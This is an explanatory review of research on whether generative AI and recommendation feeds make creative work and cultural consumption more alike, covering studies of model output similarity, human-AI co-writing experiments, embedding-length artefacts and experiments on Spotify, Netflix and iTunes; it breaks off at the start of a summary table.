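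Generative models repeat ideas, but much less than raw similarity scores suggest. Any two answers to one request share a topic, and usually a length and a tone, which raises their score even when their ideas differ. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect by comparing answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to unrelated requests, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8. In Jiang and colleagues' data, 61% of pairs exceeded 0.8, even under a sampling method meant to increase variety.

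The number of models among the most similar answers is also hard to interpret. It would be one if every model had its own way of answering, and about 22 if the models were interchangeable. The observed number, eight, lies between the two, and nobody has measured the number for 25 independent writers.

A simpler test is to count how often models give the same idea. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 mostly newer models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and had another model label what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers, and in 90.2% of answers from 43 of the models that Jiang and colleagues had tested. At the lower rate, two people who each ask a randomly chosen model will both get a river about 65% of the time. Answers about time were among the least varied of twelve topics, though, so two people would probably get the same idea less often for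 most requests.

Neither team measured how often people would compare time to a river, which is a very old metaphor. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but suspected that AI had written most of them. Without a human comparison, the high share of river answers could accurately reflect how often people use the metaphor. Wu and colleagues' book reviews are stronger evidence of narrowing because they can be compared with human reviews.

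Jiang and colleagues do not settle why different companies' models produce similar work, but they mention shared training data and training on other models' output as possible causes. Olmo 3, for instance, was trained on example answers that its makers took from Chinese models and several OpenAI models. If raters share a preference for familiar text, that would also push every company's model in the same direction.

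### Images that turn into lighthouses

A model can also drift towards common material without further training. In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) connected an image generator, Stable Diffusion XL, to LLaVA, a model that describes pictures. The generator drew a picture from a sentence, LLaVA described it in 50 words or fewer, and the generator drew a new picture from that description. The team started with 100 sentences, chosen to be as different from each other as possible, and ran each one at seven temperature settings, for a total of 700 runs of 100 rounds each.

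One run began with a prime minister worrying over a fragile peace deal, passed through people reading in a library and ended with a luxurious red room. The researchers sorted the endings of all 700 runs into 12 groups, including stormy lighthouses, Gothic cathedrals, city streets at night and palace interiors, and called the results "visual elevator music". Higher temperatures made each step more erratic but led to the same kinds of picture. The drift also appeared in all 16 pairings of four image generators with four describing models, each run 40 times. The choice of describing model explained 13.6% of the variation in how far the content moved at each step, and the image generator only 0.2%.

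The figure of 12 groups is approximate. The same method mostly produced between 15 and 20 groups when applied separately to the 100 final pictures at each temperature. The full set of 700 can't contain fewer kinds of picture than a subset of it, so the count depends partly on the grouping method. Some groups are also broad, such as one for sports and action, so although the pictures clearly converged, they did not converge on 12 specific images.

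Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them* quotes Hintze, who mainly blames the training data, whose common denominator is "what we take pictures of". On that view, repeatedly describing and regenerating pictures amplifies the imbalance in the training data, because each round gives common subjects another chance to replace rare ones. Hintze and colleagues point to a similar effect in experiments where volunteers passed stories along a chain from memory, and the stories drifted towards what the volunteers already expected.

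The computer scientist Ahmed Elgammal goes much further, arguing in *‘Visual elevator music’* (2026) that cultural stagnation is "already happening". He says it doesn't depend on companies retraining models on AI output, since the models in the loop had learned nothing new. He accepts that almost nobody uses image models this way, but regards the loop as a diagnostic tool that shows what the systems keep when nobody intervenes. He adds that culture increasingly passes through similar chains, as software turns images into text, text into images, and ranks and rewrites the results.

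Elgammal's answer justifies the experiment but not his claim that stagnation has begun. A person who rejects the lighthouse and asks for something stranger puts back information that the loop would have lost, and nobody in the experiment did this. The 50-word limit also discards most of a picture at every round, and Elgammal notes that human describers would lose detail too. To support his claim, he would need evidence that published pictures have become more alike over time, which a laboratory loop can't supply. The experiment does give a reason to expect generic results wherever companies chain models together without anyone checking the steps.

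### What restores variety

The easiest remedy is to change the prompt. Zhang and colleagues ask a model for, say, five jokes about coffee with the probability of each. A model asked for one joke tends to give the most likely one, but this prompt leads it to give a range. For poems, stories and jokes, the method made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as direct requests did and recovered about two-thirds of the variety the model had before post-training. Human ratings rose by 25.7%. Users can increase diversity further by asking only for answers with a probability below 0.10.

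*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) concludes that post-training seems to damage a model's ability to choose at random more than its ability to describe the possibilities, which would explain why the method works. In one of its tests, a model was told that it had given the digit 3 in 94.5% of its runs and was asked to match a target mix instead.

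It is less clear whether the probabilities themselves matter. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with simply asking for all the answers to questions that have many. When GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers, the simple request scored 92.8% for coverage and Zhang and colleagues' original prompt scored 77.6%. Much of the benefit may therefore come from asking for many answers at once, at least for factual lists. This may not hold for stories, where Zhang and colleagues' prompt did beat a request for a list.

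Rewording a request for a single answer helps less. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet who avoids clichés, or to work out what most models would write and then do something else. The most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%, and the embeddings spread out. The number of distinct ideas did not rise by a statistically significant amount, and the researchers didn't test the quality of the answers.

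These methods work only if someone uses them, and a person who types "write me a sad ballad" won't. Jiang and colleagues therefore want developers to build variety in during training. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that a company can add better instructions to every request behind the scenes, without users doing anything. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes at the time of use can't be enough, but the only such change they tested was switching off a model's step-by-step reasoning. That restored almost no variety, but it is little evidence about whether better prompts would.

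Developers can also change the model itself. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) reports that restoring some of a model's layers to their state before post-training made its answers to open-ended questions more varied while keeping them accurate, and that also asking the model for probabilities increased the variety further. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes methods that train on many valid answers to each request, keep good but rare answers when selecting training data, or reward novelty directly. In the formula, a reward for novelty offsets the advantage that familiar answers get from raters.

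Fine-tuning a model on one author's books replaces its average style with a particular one. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) asked 28 trained writers, nearly all from master's programmes in creative writing, and three AI models to imitate 50 acclaimed authors in passages of 200 to 450 words. When the models had only instructions and examples, expert judges who didn't know which text was which preferred the human version in 82.7% of cases. After the models were fine-tuned on each author's complete works, the experts preferred the AI version in 62% of cases. The 131 lay judges preferred AI writing under both conditions.

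Fine-tuning also made AI prose harder for software to detect. In a companion study, *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), detectors flagged 97% of the texts that models wrote from instructions and examples but only 3% of those from fine-tuned models. Estimates of how much online text AI writes will therefore miss nearly all such writing. The low detection rate suggests that the fine-tuned texts had lost a style common to AI prose, but neither study measured whether they differed more from one another. Fifty models tuned on fifty authors should produce more varied styles, though if most users picked the same few famous authors, their texts would converge on those authors' styles.

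## What happens to variety when people create with AI

In most experiments, some of the similarity among a model's suggestions carries over into people's finished work, even though they can rewrite or ignore what the model gives them. The same experiments usually find that each person's work improves, so people have little reason to notice the loss of variety they cause.

### Better stories that resemble one another

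Much of the later research builds on the story experiment in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024). Doshi and Hauser asked 293 people in Britain to write an eight-sentence story about an adventure at sea, in the jungle or on another planet. About a third wrote alone. Another third could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence story idea, and the rest could ask for up to five. Nobody could paste an idea into the story. Another 600 people then rated about six stories each, without knowing which writers had been able to use AI.

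Novelty ratings were 5.4% higher for writers who could get one idea from AI and 8.1% higher for those who could get five. Ratings of usefulness, meaning how suitable and publishable the story was, rose by 3.7% and 9.0%. Most of the gain went to writers who had scored low on an earlier creativity test, which asked for ten words as different from each other as possible. With five ideas available, their stories were rated about as highly as those of the high scorers, who gained almost nothing.

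The stories also became more alike. Doshi and Hauser scored each story's similarity to the others in its group from 0 to 100, by comparing its embedding with the average of theirs. Access to one AI idea raised similarity by 0.87 points, and access to five raised it by 0.72. These rises are small, but the unaided stories' scores spanned only 8.1 points, so each rise was about a tenth of that range. Having five ideas instead of one made little difference, presumably because the same model produced all five in answer to the same request.

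Readers judge a story's novelty against what they have read before, so a story can be rated as more novel and still resemble the others. A reader who saw only two sea stories could not know that many other writers had used a similar plot. If such stories became common, readers would probably start to recognise the plots, and the gain in rated novelty would shrink. The experiment had only one round, so it could not test this.

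### Why no single writer has a reason to stop

Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma, in which each person does better by making a choice that leaves the group worse off. A formula from *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* makes it possible to work out how little any one writer contributes to the loss. Suppose a fraction x of a group uses AI. Two works picked at random are both unaided with probability (1 − x)², both AI-assisted with probability x², and one of each with probability 2x(1 − x). Therefore

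collective diversity = (1 − x)² H + x² A + 2x(1 − x) M

where H is the average difference between two unaided works, A the average difference between two AI-assisted works, and M the average difference between one of each.

For example, if H = 1, A = 0.7 and M = 0.95, diversity falls from 1 to 0.9 when half the group uses AI, and to 0.7 when everyone does. The second half to adopt AI therefore reduces diversity twice as much as the first. In a group of 1,000 writers, the 501st to adopt AI lowers diversity by about 0.0003 and keeps the whole gain in quality. If she gives up AI, she loses that gain while the other 500 keep using it.

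Early use of AI can add variety because the first few AI-assisted works are a new kind of work, while later ones resemble them. If AI-assisted works differ so strongly from unaided ones that M is 1.1, diversity rises to 1.02 when a fifth of the group uses AI, then falls as more people do. Several curves in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity* rise and then fall in this way.

Participants in that study wrote very short stories and invented scientific hypotheses. When asked why stars might be vanishing from the sky one by one, people working without AI suggested an artist erasing an illusion, a passing cloud and aliens draining the stars' energy. Three sample answers from the AI all involved dark matter. In one part of the study, three groups of 50 people could choose whether to accept AI help with the hypotheses. The table compares each whole group, including those who declined help, with people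 who worked alone (set at 1).

| Help on offer | Share who accepted | Diversity | Quality | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI writes the answer and the person copies it | 50% | 0.84 | 1.24 | 0.60 |
| AI drafts and the person finishes | 53% | 0.94 | 1.03 | 0.79 |
| AI gives ideas and the person writes | 67% | 1.05 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

Copying reduced variety the most, but it also got the best ratings and saved the most time. People who only want a good answer quickly therefore have the most reason to copy, even though it does the group the most harm. With 50 people in each group, differences as small as 0.05 could easily be due to chance.

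### How large the effect is

The most recent meta-analysis, *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026), pools 61 comparisons from 19 studies of people who worked with generative AI and people who worked alone. A conference paper on the same data, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), puts the average effect at d = 0.334, meaning that AI raised similarity by about a third of a standard deviation. If similarity scores follow a bell curve, the typical AI-assisted work resembles the rest of its group more closely than 63% of unaided works resemble theirs. The researchers found no sign that selective publication of positive results explained the effect.

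Dolan (2026) reports in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* that this effect was strongest when people had to solve a defined problem, such as how to improve public transport, and weaker in open exercises such as listing uses for a paperclip. There was no strong evidence of a difference between the open exercises, writing and visual art. Most of the studies used text tools, and too few covered music to conclude much about songs.

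An earlier meta-analysis, Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel's *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), found a much larger loss of variety. It pooled 28 studies with 8,214 participants. According to its abstract, reproduced in infoDOCKET's *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), AI improved people's creative performance by 0.27 standard deviations and reduced the diversity of their ideas by 0.86. Both reviews found a loss, but de Rooij and Biskjaer's later figure is probably the better guide to its size, because they selected studies specifically for measuring similarity between people's work.

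De Rooij and Biskjaer also found a small effect outside the laboratory, in comparisons of essays and artworks from before and after AI tools spread. They found some early evidence that convergence persists after people stop using the tools. Each finding rests on only a few studies.

### Which part of the work the person does

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, tested where a person adds the most variety to a story that AI mostly writes. Each story went through six stages: a plan, a draft, and two rounds of review and revision. A different person, or a separate run of GPT-4 Turbo, carried out each stage.

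Raters gave the all-AI stories an average creativity score of 5.10 on a seven-point scale, and the all-human stories 4.35. But the AI stories written from the same prompt were less varied, with a collective diversity of 0.19, compared with 0.53 for people. For example, two separate AI chains both included a researcher who treats a conscious AI as compensation for the loss of his daughter.

Li and colleagues then gave people one role and left the rest to AI. The diversity of the final stories was 0.40 when people revised, 0.36 when they planned, 0.28 when they wrote the draft and 0.21 when they only reviewed. Reviewing made no measurable difference to diversity, largely because the AI reviser seldom took the advice. The comparison favoured human revisers because they worked on each story twice and planners only once.

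More diversity survived when later stages could not easily remove what a person had contributed. AI revisers mostly reworded or expanded the text, while people more often cut or changed parts of the plot. When people wrote the plan, AI mostly kept its plot and changed the wording, and diversity fell by 0.04 between the draft and the final version. When people wrote the draft from an AI plan, diversity fell by 0.076, although the two kinds of draft were about equally diverse.

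Li and colleagues recommend planning as the best role for a person, arguing that it adds variety without lowering creativity. The evidence that it adds variety is stronger than the evidence that it doesn't lower creativity. Average creativity ranged from 4.54 when people revised to 5.33 when they reviewed, but the differences between the four roles were not statistically significant. With about 24 stories per role, the test could have missed a moderate loss of creativity.

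*Dynamics of Collective Diversity* seems to point the other way, since groups kept more variety when AI supplied the ideas and people wrote the text than when the roles were reversed. But in that study the person's text was final, while in Li and colleagues' chains AI revised a person's draft twice. Both results fit the view that variety suffers when AI produces the final text. Doshi and Hauser's writers also produced the final text, and their stories still converged slightly.

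Using several models also helps. In *Dynamics of Collective Diversity*, a mixture of five models that answered in the voices of many invented characters kept more variety than a single model in most arrangements. An individual user would gain little, though, because the benefit appears only across the whole group.

### Rewards for originality and personalised assistants

The dilemma assumes that writers gain from quality and lose nothing by resembling each other. Jo and Raghavan (2026) changed that assumption in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*. In one trial, 200 people wrote short stories, and in another, 400 people wrote a sales pitch for a digital camera. Half of each group could use a chatbot freely. Within each half, some competed for bonuses that went only to the most original entries, while others earned a bonus for meeting a standard of technical quality.

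Among people with the chatbot, those rewarded for originality wrote more varied pitches on six of seven embedding measures. Their stories also tended to be more varied, but the difference was not statistically significant. The reward did not close the gap in variety with people who wrote alone, and it came with slightly lower technical quality. Because the reward combined a goal of originality with a contest that had few winners, it is unclear from the trials which mattered more.

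In the pitch trial, people rewarded for originality still used the chatbot but copied less from it. They took a median of 67% of their text word for word from the AI, compared with 87% for people rewarded for quality. Editing restored a lot of variety in every group. On average, the chatbot's first full drafts were 43% more similar to one another than the submitted texts were.

People who copied more also reported more experience with AI. This is only a correlation, but it does not support the hope that users will learn to get more original work from the tools with experience.

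The case for personalised assistants is weaker. In *Personalized AI Scaffolds Synergistic Multi-Turn Collaboration in Creative Work*, Kelley, De Cremer and Riedl (2025) had 331 people write a marketing campaign for a lab-grown meat company. Some used a generic assistant, and others used one that knew about their personality, skills and way of working. The fully personalised assistant led to better campaigns, according to an AI model whose scores closely tracked human experts' scores.

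Kelley and colleagues also measured each campaign's distinctiveness, meaning how far it lay from the average campaign. Campaigns written by AI alone scored 31.8. Those written by people scored 53.7 with the generic assistant and 52.3 with the fully personalised one, so personalisation made no overall difference. It did raise the score by about 20 points among the best third of campaigns. But if the overall averages were the same, the other campaigns were probably less distinctive with personalisation. Comparing only the best campaigns is also risky, because the assistant affected which ones those were.

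### Similar wording, different approaches

Some of the convergence may be superficial, as Burtch found in 61,565 programs submitted to data-science contests between 2019 and mid-2026. His simplest example is the random seed, a number programmers set so that a program makes the same random choices each time it runs. Almost any number will do, but many people choose 42, a joke from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. Among programs that set a seed, the share using 42 rose by about 0.3 percentage points a month before ChatGPT's release and by about 1.2 points a month afterwards, reaching 91.9% by May 2026.

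The convergence was strongest in variable names and in the code for loading data and drawing charts. The choice of machine-learning algorithm was unaffected. Burtch attributes this difference to contestants telling the AI which method to use and leaving the details to it. The pattern also held among contestants who had competed before ChatGPT existed, so an influx of beginners doesn't explain it.

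By this reasoning, a contest is a favourable case for variety, because contestants care about the method and win by finding a better one. Someone who asks a music generator for a sad ballad leaves the melody, words and arrangement to the model, so songs made this way could converge in substance as well as surface. Burtch expects more convergence in approach where people have no reason to stand out. Even in the contests, submissions were somewhat more similar in approach where more of them appeared to be AI-written, though this association was about half as strong as the one for wording.

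### When a similarity score measures length

Most of these studies rely on embedding similarity, which can rise or fall without any change in what people write about. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Fengming Liu and Mingyu Shu re-examined a finding from Liu's earlier work on two political Reddit forums. Conservative users' comments had seemed to become more alike after late 2022, while liberal users' comments had changed much less.

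Liu and Shu first cut 20,000 long comments to their first 10 words, then their first 20, and so on up to 150. The average similarity rose from 0.904 at 10 words to 0.968 at 150, although the people and topics stayed the same. This rise was eight times as large as the effect the original study had reported. With that study's embedding model, longer texts lie closer to a direction that all texts share.

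Comment length also explains the timing of the apparent convergence. Conservative users' comments shrank from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022, then stopped shrinking. Similarity fell along with length and then levelled off. The original analysis projected the fall forward, so the levelling off looked like a new convergence that began around the time ChatGPT appeared.

The placebo test checks how much of such a result can come from comment length alone. Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a randomly chosen one of about the same length, regardless of who wrote it, when, or about what. They did this fifty times, repeating the whole analysis each time. On average, the placebo reproduced 81% of the apparent difference between conservative and liberal users.

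The same thing happened on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. After ChatGPT's release, the similarity of answers on two technical sites jumped by about 1.6 times its usual monthly variation. The placebo jumped by even more, because the answers had grown longer. Once Liu and Shu accounted for length, they found no convergence there with any of the three embedding models they tried. Major news events can also cause misleading rises in similarity, as when comments on the political forums became more alike for a few weeks because people were discussing the same thing.

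These results undermine claims that whole platforms have converged since ChatGPT when the only evidence is a rise in raw similarity, but they don't show that no platform has converged. Liu and Shu reviewed 31 studies that use such measures and judged that six of the 12 that compare different periods were at appreciable risk of this error, compared with four of the other 19. They include the study of online petitions described earlier among those at risk. Its comparison between countries controls for changes in length that happened everywhere, but not for changes caused by the writing tool itself. The essays from before and after AI tools spread, which are part of de Rooij and Biskjaer's evidence from outside the laboratory, need the same check.

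Controlled experiments are safer because everyone writes on the same topics at the same time and participants are randomly assigned to use AI. Length can still distort their results, since AI can make texts longer. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, the AI-assisted stories were 10% to 17% longer than the unaided ones. When Liu and Shu measured the stories again with three other embedding models, the effect of having one AI idea was between 0.29 and 0.50 standard deviations, compared with 0.56 in the published data. When they controlled for length using the model that had given misleading results in the Reddit study, the effect was 0.21 and just short of statistical significance. The convergence is therefore probably real but smaller than it first appeared.

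A common correction can make similar texts look more varied than they are. Researchers often subtract the average embedding from each text's embedding, to remove what all the texts share, and then rescale each result to a standard length. In Doshi and Hauser's data, this made the AI-assisted stories look more varied than the unaided ones. The AI-assisted stories lie close to the average, so little is left of each after the subtraction, and rescaling magnifies the small differences between them. Burtch found no significant narrowing on either of his two measures of similarity in approach. He applied this correction to one, but the other, which counts the independent ways in which the programs in a contest differ, doesn't involve rescaling.

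## How recommendation feeds change what people see in common

Whether two people encounter the same work depends largely on the software that chooses what to show them. Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026) report in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* that recommendations drive about 80% of viewing on Netflix, which came to 97 billion hours in the first half of 2026.

Recommending works that are already popular increases the overlap in what people see, because those works gain still more plays, while personalisation reduces it by giving people with different tastes different works. Most feeds do both, which is one reason experiments have found overlap rising in some settings and falling in others.

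### Popularity feedback

Suppose a service has 48 equally good songs, each with one play to start with, and every new listener plays the one song that the feed picks. The feed picks song i with probability

P(i) = nᵢ^α / (n₁^α + n₂^α + … + n₄₈^α)

where nᵢ is the number of plays song i has had so far. The power α sets how strongly the feed favours popular songs. If α is 0, every song has the same chance. The middle columns of the table show what happens when only two songs compete and one of them has 60% of the plays.

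| α | Leading song's chance of the next play | Its lead over time | Long-run audience overlap with 48 songs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55% | Shrinks | 0.021 |
| 1 | 60% | Stays the same on average | 0.041 on average |
| 2 | 69% | Grows | Close to 1 |

When α is below 1, the leading song's chance of the next play is smaller than its share of past plays, so the shares even out and the overlap falls to 1/48. At exactly 1, each song's chance equals its share, so a lead gained by luck in the first few plays never fades. In the long run, every division of the plays among the 48 songs is equally likely, and the overlap averages 2/49, about the same as if there were 24 equally popular songs. Above 1, one song ends up with nearly all the plays, and early luck determines which one.

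Real songs differ in quality, and strong popularity feedback can turn a small difference into a hit. If each song's chance of being played is proportional to its quality q times nᵢ^α, the shares for α below 1 settle in proportion to q^(1/(1 − α)). A song that is 20% better than another gets 1.2 times as many plays if the feed ignores popularity, 1.44 times as many if α is 0.5, and 6.2 times as many if α is 0.9.

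### Taste groups

Now suppose the audience is half jazz fans and half punk fans, and the catalogue has 50 jazz songs and 50 punk songs. Two people picked at random come from the same group half the time, so the overall overlap is the average of the overlap within groups and the overlap between them. In the table, a popularity feed is one that has narrowed its listeners' plays to five equally popular songs.

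| Who hears what | Overlap within a group | Overlap between groups | Overall overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks at random from all 100 songs | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Each group picks at random from its own 50 songs | 0.02 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Everyone gets the same popularity feed | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Each group gets its own popularity feed | 0.20 | 0 | 0.10 |

In the first two rows, sorting listeners by taste doubles the overlap within each group and removes it between groups, but overall overlap stays the same. Separate popularity feeds give ten times as much overall overlap as random choice but half as much as one feed for everybody. An experiment could therefore find that the same personalised feed raises or lowers overlap, depending on what the comparison group gets.

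### The Music Lab

The best-known test of popularity feedback is the Music Lab, which Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) describe in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. They offered 14,341 people, most of them recruited through a website for teenagers, a list of 48 unknown songs by unknown bands. Participants could listen to a song, rate it and then download it. Some saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly assigned the others to eight "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. The counts in each world started from zero.

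The team ran the experiment twice, first with the songs in a grid in random order and then with the songs listed from most to least downloaded. In both versions, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than among people who saw no counts, and the inequality was greater in the second version. The popularity of a given song also differed more from world to world in the second version. The songs that did best without counts never did very badly in any world, and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible.

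This is roughly what the model predicts for songs of different quality when α is close to 1. If α were far below 1, the same songs would have been hits in every world, and if it were far above 1, one song in each world would have received nearly all the downloads. The download counts gave people in the same world more in common, but a hit in their world might have been obscure in another. Participants took part only once and couldn't discuss the songs, so Salganik and colleagues expect social influence to be much stronger in real markets.

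### Recommendations compared with none

The Music Lab had a popularity list but no personalisation. In *Will the Global Village Fracture Into Tribes?*, Hosanagar, Fleder and colleagues (2014) studied a free add-on to Apple's iTunes. When a user played a song, the add-on suggested music by the six artists it rated most similar. They compared 858 people who signed up in March 2007 with 858 similar people who signed up only from May onwards. In the March group, the share of pairs who had added songs by at least one of the same artists to their libraries rose from 24% in January and February to 46% in March and April. In the later group, it stayed at about 20%.

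Users of the add-on also acquired far more music, 173,088 songs compared with 97,226 in the previous two months, which alone would make them more likely to have artists in common. To remove this effect, Hosanagar and colleagues compared the earlier songs with equally large random samples of the later ones. The share of pairs with a common artist still rose to 35%, so a little under half of the increase came from people choosing a more similar mix of artists.

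They also checked whether listeners were splitting into groups, and found that people who had started out with very different libraries became more alike too. This may be because the add-on based its suggestions mainly on the artist who was playing, so a jazz fan and a punk fan who both played the same artist got much the same list.

The study has two weaknesses. People chose whether to install the add-on, and those about to explore new music may have been more likely to install it. Having one artist in common is also a weak measure of similarity for people who were adding more than a hundred songs every two months. On a stricter measure, the average cosine similarity between two people's purchases, the March group's score rose only from about 0.010 to 0.016.

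*How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?* (Lee and Hosanagar, 2017) reports a randomised experiment on the Canadian website of a large North American retailer. Over two weeks in August 2013, 1,138,238 people looked at 82,290 products on the site. A tenth of visitors saw a panel of items that other viewers of the same product had also viewed, another tenth saw items that its buyers had also bought, and the rest saw no panel.

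Both recommendation panels concentrated sales. With the panel based on purchases, the top product subcategory's share of sales rose from 2.2% to 5.6%, and the top five's share rose from 10.0% to 14.5%. Shoppers also bought from a wider range of subcategories, but they tended to branch out into the same ones. Niche products sold more with recommendations than without, but they lost market share because popular products gained more. There was no clear change in how varied each person's purchases were, though most buyers bought only one item, which left little variety to measure.

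In *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*, Fleder and Hosanagar (2009) found through simulation that recommenders can lead each person to new products while leading everyone to the same ones. Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020) illustrate this in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*. Four users each consume one different item, A, B, C or D, and a recommender then leads all four to consume both A and B. Each person now consumes twice as many different items, but all four consume the same ones.

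### Personalisation compared with popularity lists

Holtz and colleagues' own experiment, on Spotify, produced the opposite pattern. It covered 852,937 subscribers in 17 countries who had never streamed a podcast there. For two weeks in spring 2019, the app's home screen showed each of them a shelf of ten podcasts. Some saw the ten most popular among people of their age group, gender and country. The others saw ten that a neural network chose based on their music listening and demographic details.

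Personalisation raised the number of podcasts streamed by 28.9%. Among people who streamed at least one, the variety of categories each person listened to was 11.5% lower. Listeners also differed more from one another, as each person's mix of categories was 6.0% further from the average mix.

The fall in individual diversity is the weaker of these findings. Many users streamed only one or two podcasts, and about a third of podcasts carry more than one category label. A person who streams a single podcast labelled both comedy and family therefore scores as a more varied listener than someone who streams one labelled only comedy. Holtz and colleagues could not tell how much of the fall occurred because personalised lists contained podcasts with fewer labels.

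Holtz and colleagues also measured how concentrated listening was on particular podcasts, which doesn't depend on labels. They used the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every podcast has the same number of plays and nearly 1 when one podcast has them all. Across the top 1,000 podcasts, it also fell, from 0.692 to 0.642.

Larger and more recent evidence comes from an experiment on 8,559,252 Netflix subscribers between February and April 2025, analysed by Aridor and colleagues, all of whom worked at the company. For 60 days, some subscribers kept the recommender as it stood at the start, while the rest received every improvement as Netflix released it. The improvements increased viewing and moved it from the biggest hits towards moderately popular titles, but made little difference to the most obscure ones.

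Aridor and colleagues explain this with a model in which the recommender tries to identify each person's favourite title and falls back on the biggest hit when it fails. For example, half of viewers might most enjoy the hit, 30% a moderately popular film and 20% an obscure one. If the software identifies the favourites of half of the middle group and a tenth of the smallest, it recommends the hit to 83% of viewers, the middle film to 15% and the obscure one to 2%. If better software identifies the favourites of 80% and 15% of those groups, the shares become 73%, 24% and 3%, and the chance that two viewers get the same recommendation falls from 0.71 to 0.59. The middle film gains most because it has enough viewers for the software to learn who likes it.

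Obscure titles and newly generated songs have too few viewers or listeners for that, so a recommender of this kind would rarely find an audience for new machine-made songs, even on a service that doesn't exclude them from recommendations.

*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), another study of Netflix, comes closest to measuring audience overlap. It uses a statistical model of viewers' choices to estimate what people would watch under other recommenders, and it reports the sum of squared shares, which is the audience overlap. Replacing the current system with a popularity ranking would raise that sum by 42.5%, equivalent to cutting the effective number of titles by 30%. Matrix factorisation, an older way of personalising by hidden traits, would raise it by 37.5%. These are model estimates, not experimental results, but they suggest that older personalised systems concentrated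 viewing almost as much as popularity lists. Studies from the 2000s and 2010s may therefore overstate how far today's feeds concentrate attention.

### Feeds that learn from their own effects

Developers regularly retrain recommenders on users' behaviour, which depends partly on earlier recommendations. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, by Chaney and colleagues, simulates this loop with 100 users and ten new items at each step. Each user picks one item based on how much they expect to like it and its position in the recommended list. An item in tenth place gets only about 16% as much weight as one in first place.

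One simulation study compared five recommendation systems with an ideal one that knew every user's true tastes. When each system was trained only once, users became slightly more alike than their tastes warranted, but this effect faded. When the systems were retrained at every step, all except random recommendation made users more alike than their tastes warranted, without making them better off. Recommending the most popular items had the largest effect on how alike randomly paired users became, followed by matrix factorisation and a system based on friends' choices. Matching items to users by their attributes had the smallest effect. The users served worst tended to be those who had become most like the people closest to them in taste.

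The simulated recommenders probably look worse than real ones because each simulated user is assumed to know already, on average, 98% of what an item is worth to them. A recommendation can therefore mislead them but gives them almost no useful information. People on Netflix or Spotify, by contrast, don't know most of the catalogue.

Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) observed the same kind of loop on a real short-video platform in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*. The platform ran a campaign of videos in which celebrities urged people to sleep, and ranked these videos higher between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen group of users. That group's late-night use rose by 14.75% and its total use by 2.18% in the campaign week, and use remained higher for weeks afterwards.

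The researchers think the feed had been showing some people too few celebrity videos for the software to detect their interest. The campaign supplied the missing data, and the software kept recommending similar videos after the campaign ended. On Spotify, the effects of the podcast shelf faded quickly after the experiment. Spotify had drawn up those recommendations beforehand and didn't update them as people responded, but it also removed the shelf for a while, which would have weakened any lasting effect.

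Luo and colleagues' results show how a feed can keep a whole category of video from reaching people who would enjoy it, but not whether users ended up with more videos in common. *PersonaAct* (2026), another study of short video, comes closer to answering that question but doesn't settle it. It used software agents that imitated users and opened new accounts on the Chinese site Bilibili. During 800 interactions, the diversity of categories the site recommended fell by 20% for one agent and 40% for another. This is evidence that individual users are shown less variety over time, though it comes from only two simulated users.

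*Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that test accounts received less popular videos towards the end of a session than at the start. This happened even to accounts that had expressed no interests, so personalisation alone can't explain it. An account's location also strongly affected which videos it received, so two people in the same country would probably see more of the same videos than two people in different countries, even before the feed learned anything about their tastes.

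The largest set of real viewing histories comes from *SILC* (2026), a paper on delivering short videos more efficiently. Its researchers paid 100 TikTok users for 170 to 450 days of their viewing records, which contained 3.9 million different videos. A small number of videos had a very large share of the plays, and the paper cites this as evidence that users' viewing is highly likely to overlap.

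The total of 3.9 million videos is compatible with very different amounts of overlap. Each person could have watched 39,000 videos that none of the others saw. Or each could have watched 50,000 drawn from ten million equally popular videos, in which case any two people would have about 250 in common, or 0.5% of what each had watched. The overlap would be larger if some videos were hits. Counting the videos that each pair of participants had both watched would measure the overlap directly.

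A platform could test how its personalised feed affects shared viewing by showing some users random posts instead. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) describes a trial of this kind with eight million users of an Indian video app, though it was about toxic content. To measure overlap, a platform could count the videos that pairs of users in each group had both watched.

### Why the results differ

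The studies disagree less than they seem to, because they compared different things.

| Study | Comparison | Variety of each person's choices | Concentration or overlap across people |
|---|---|---|---|
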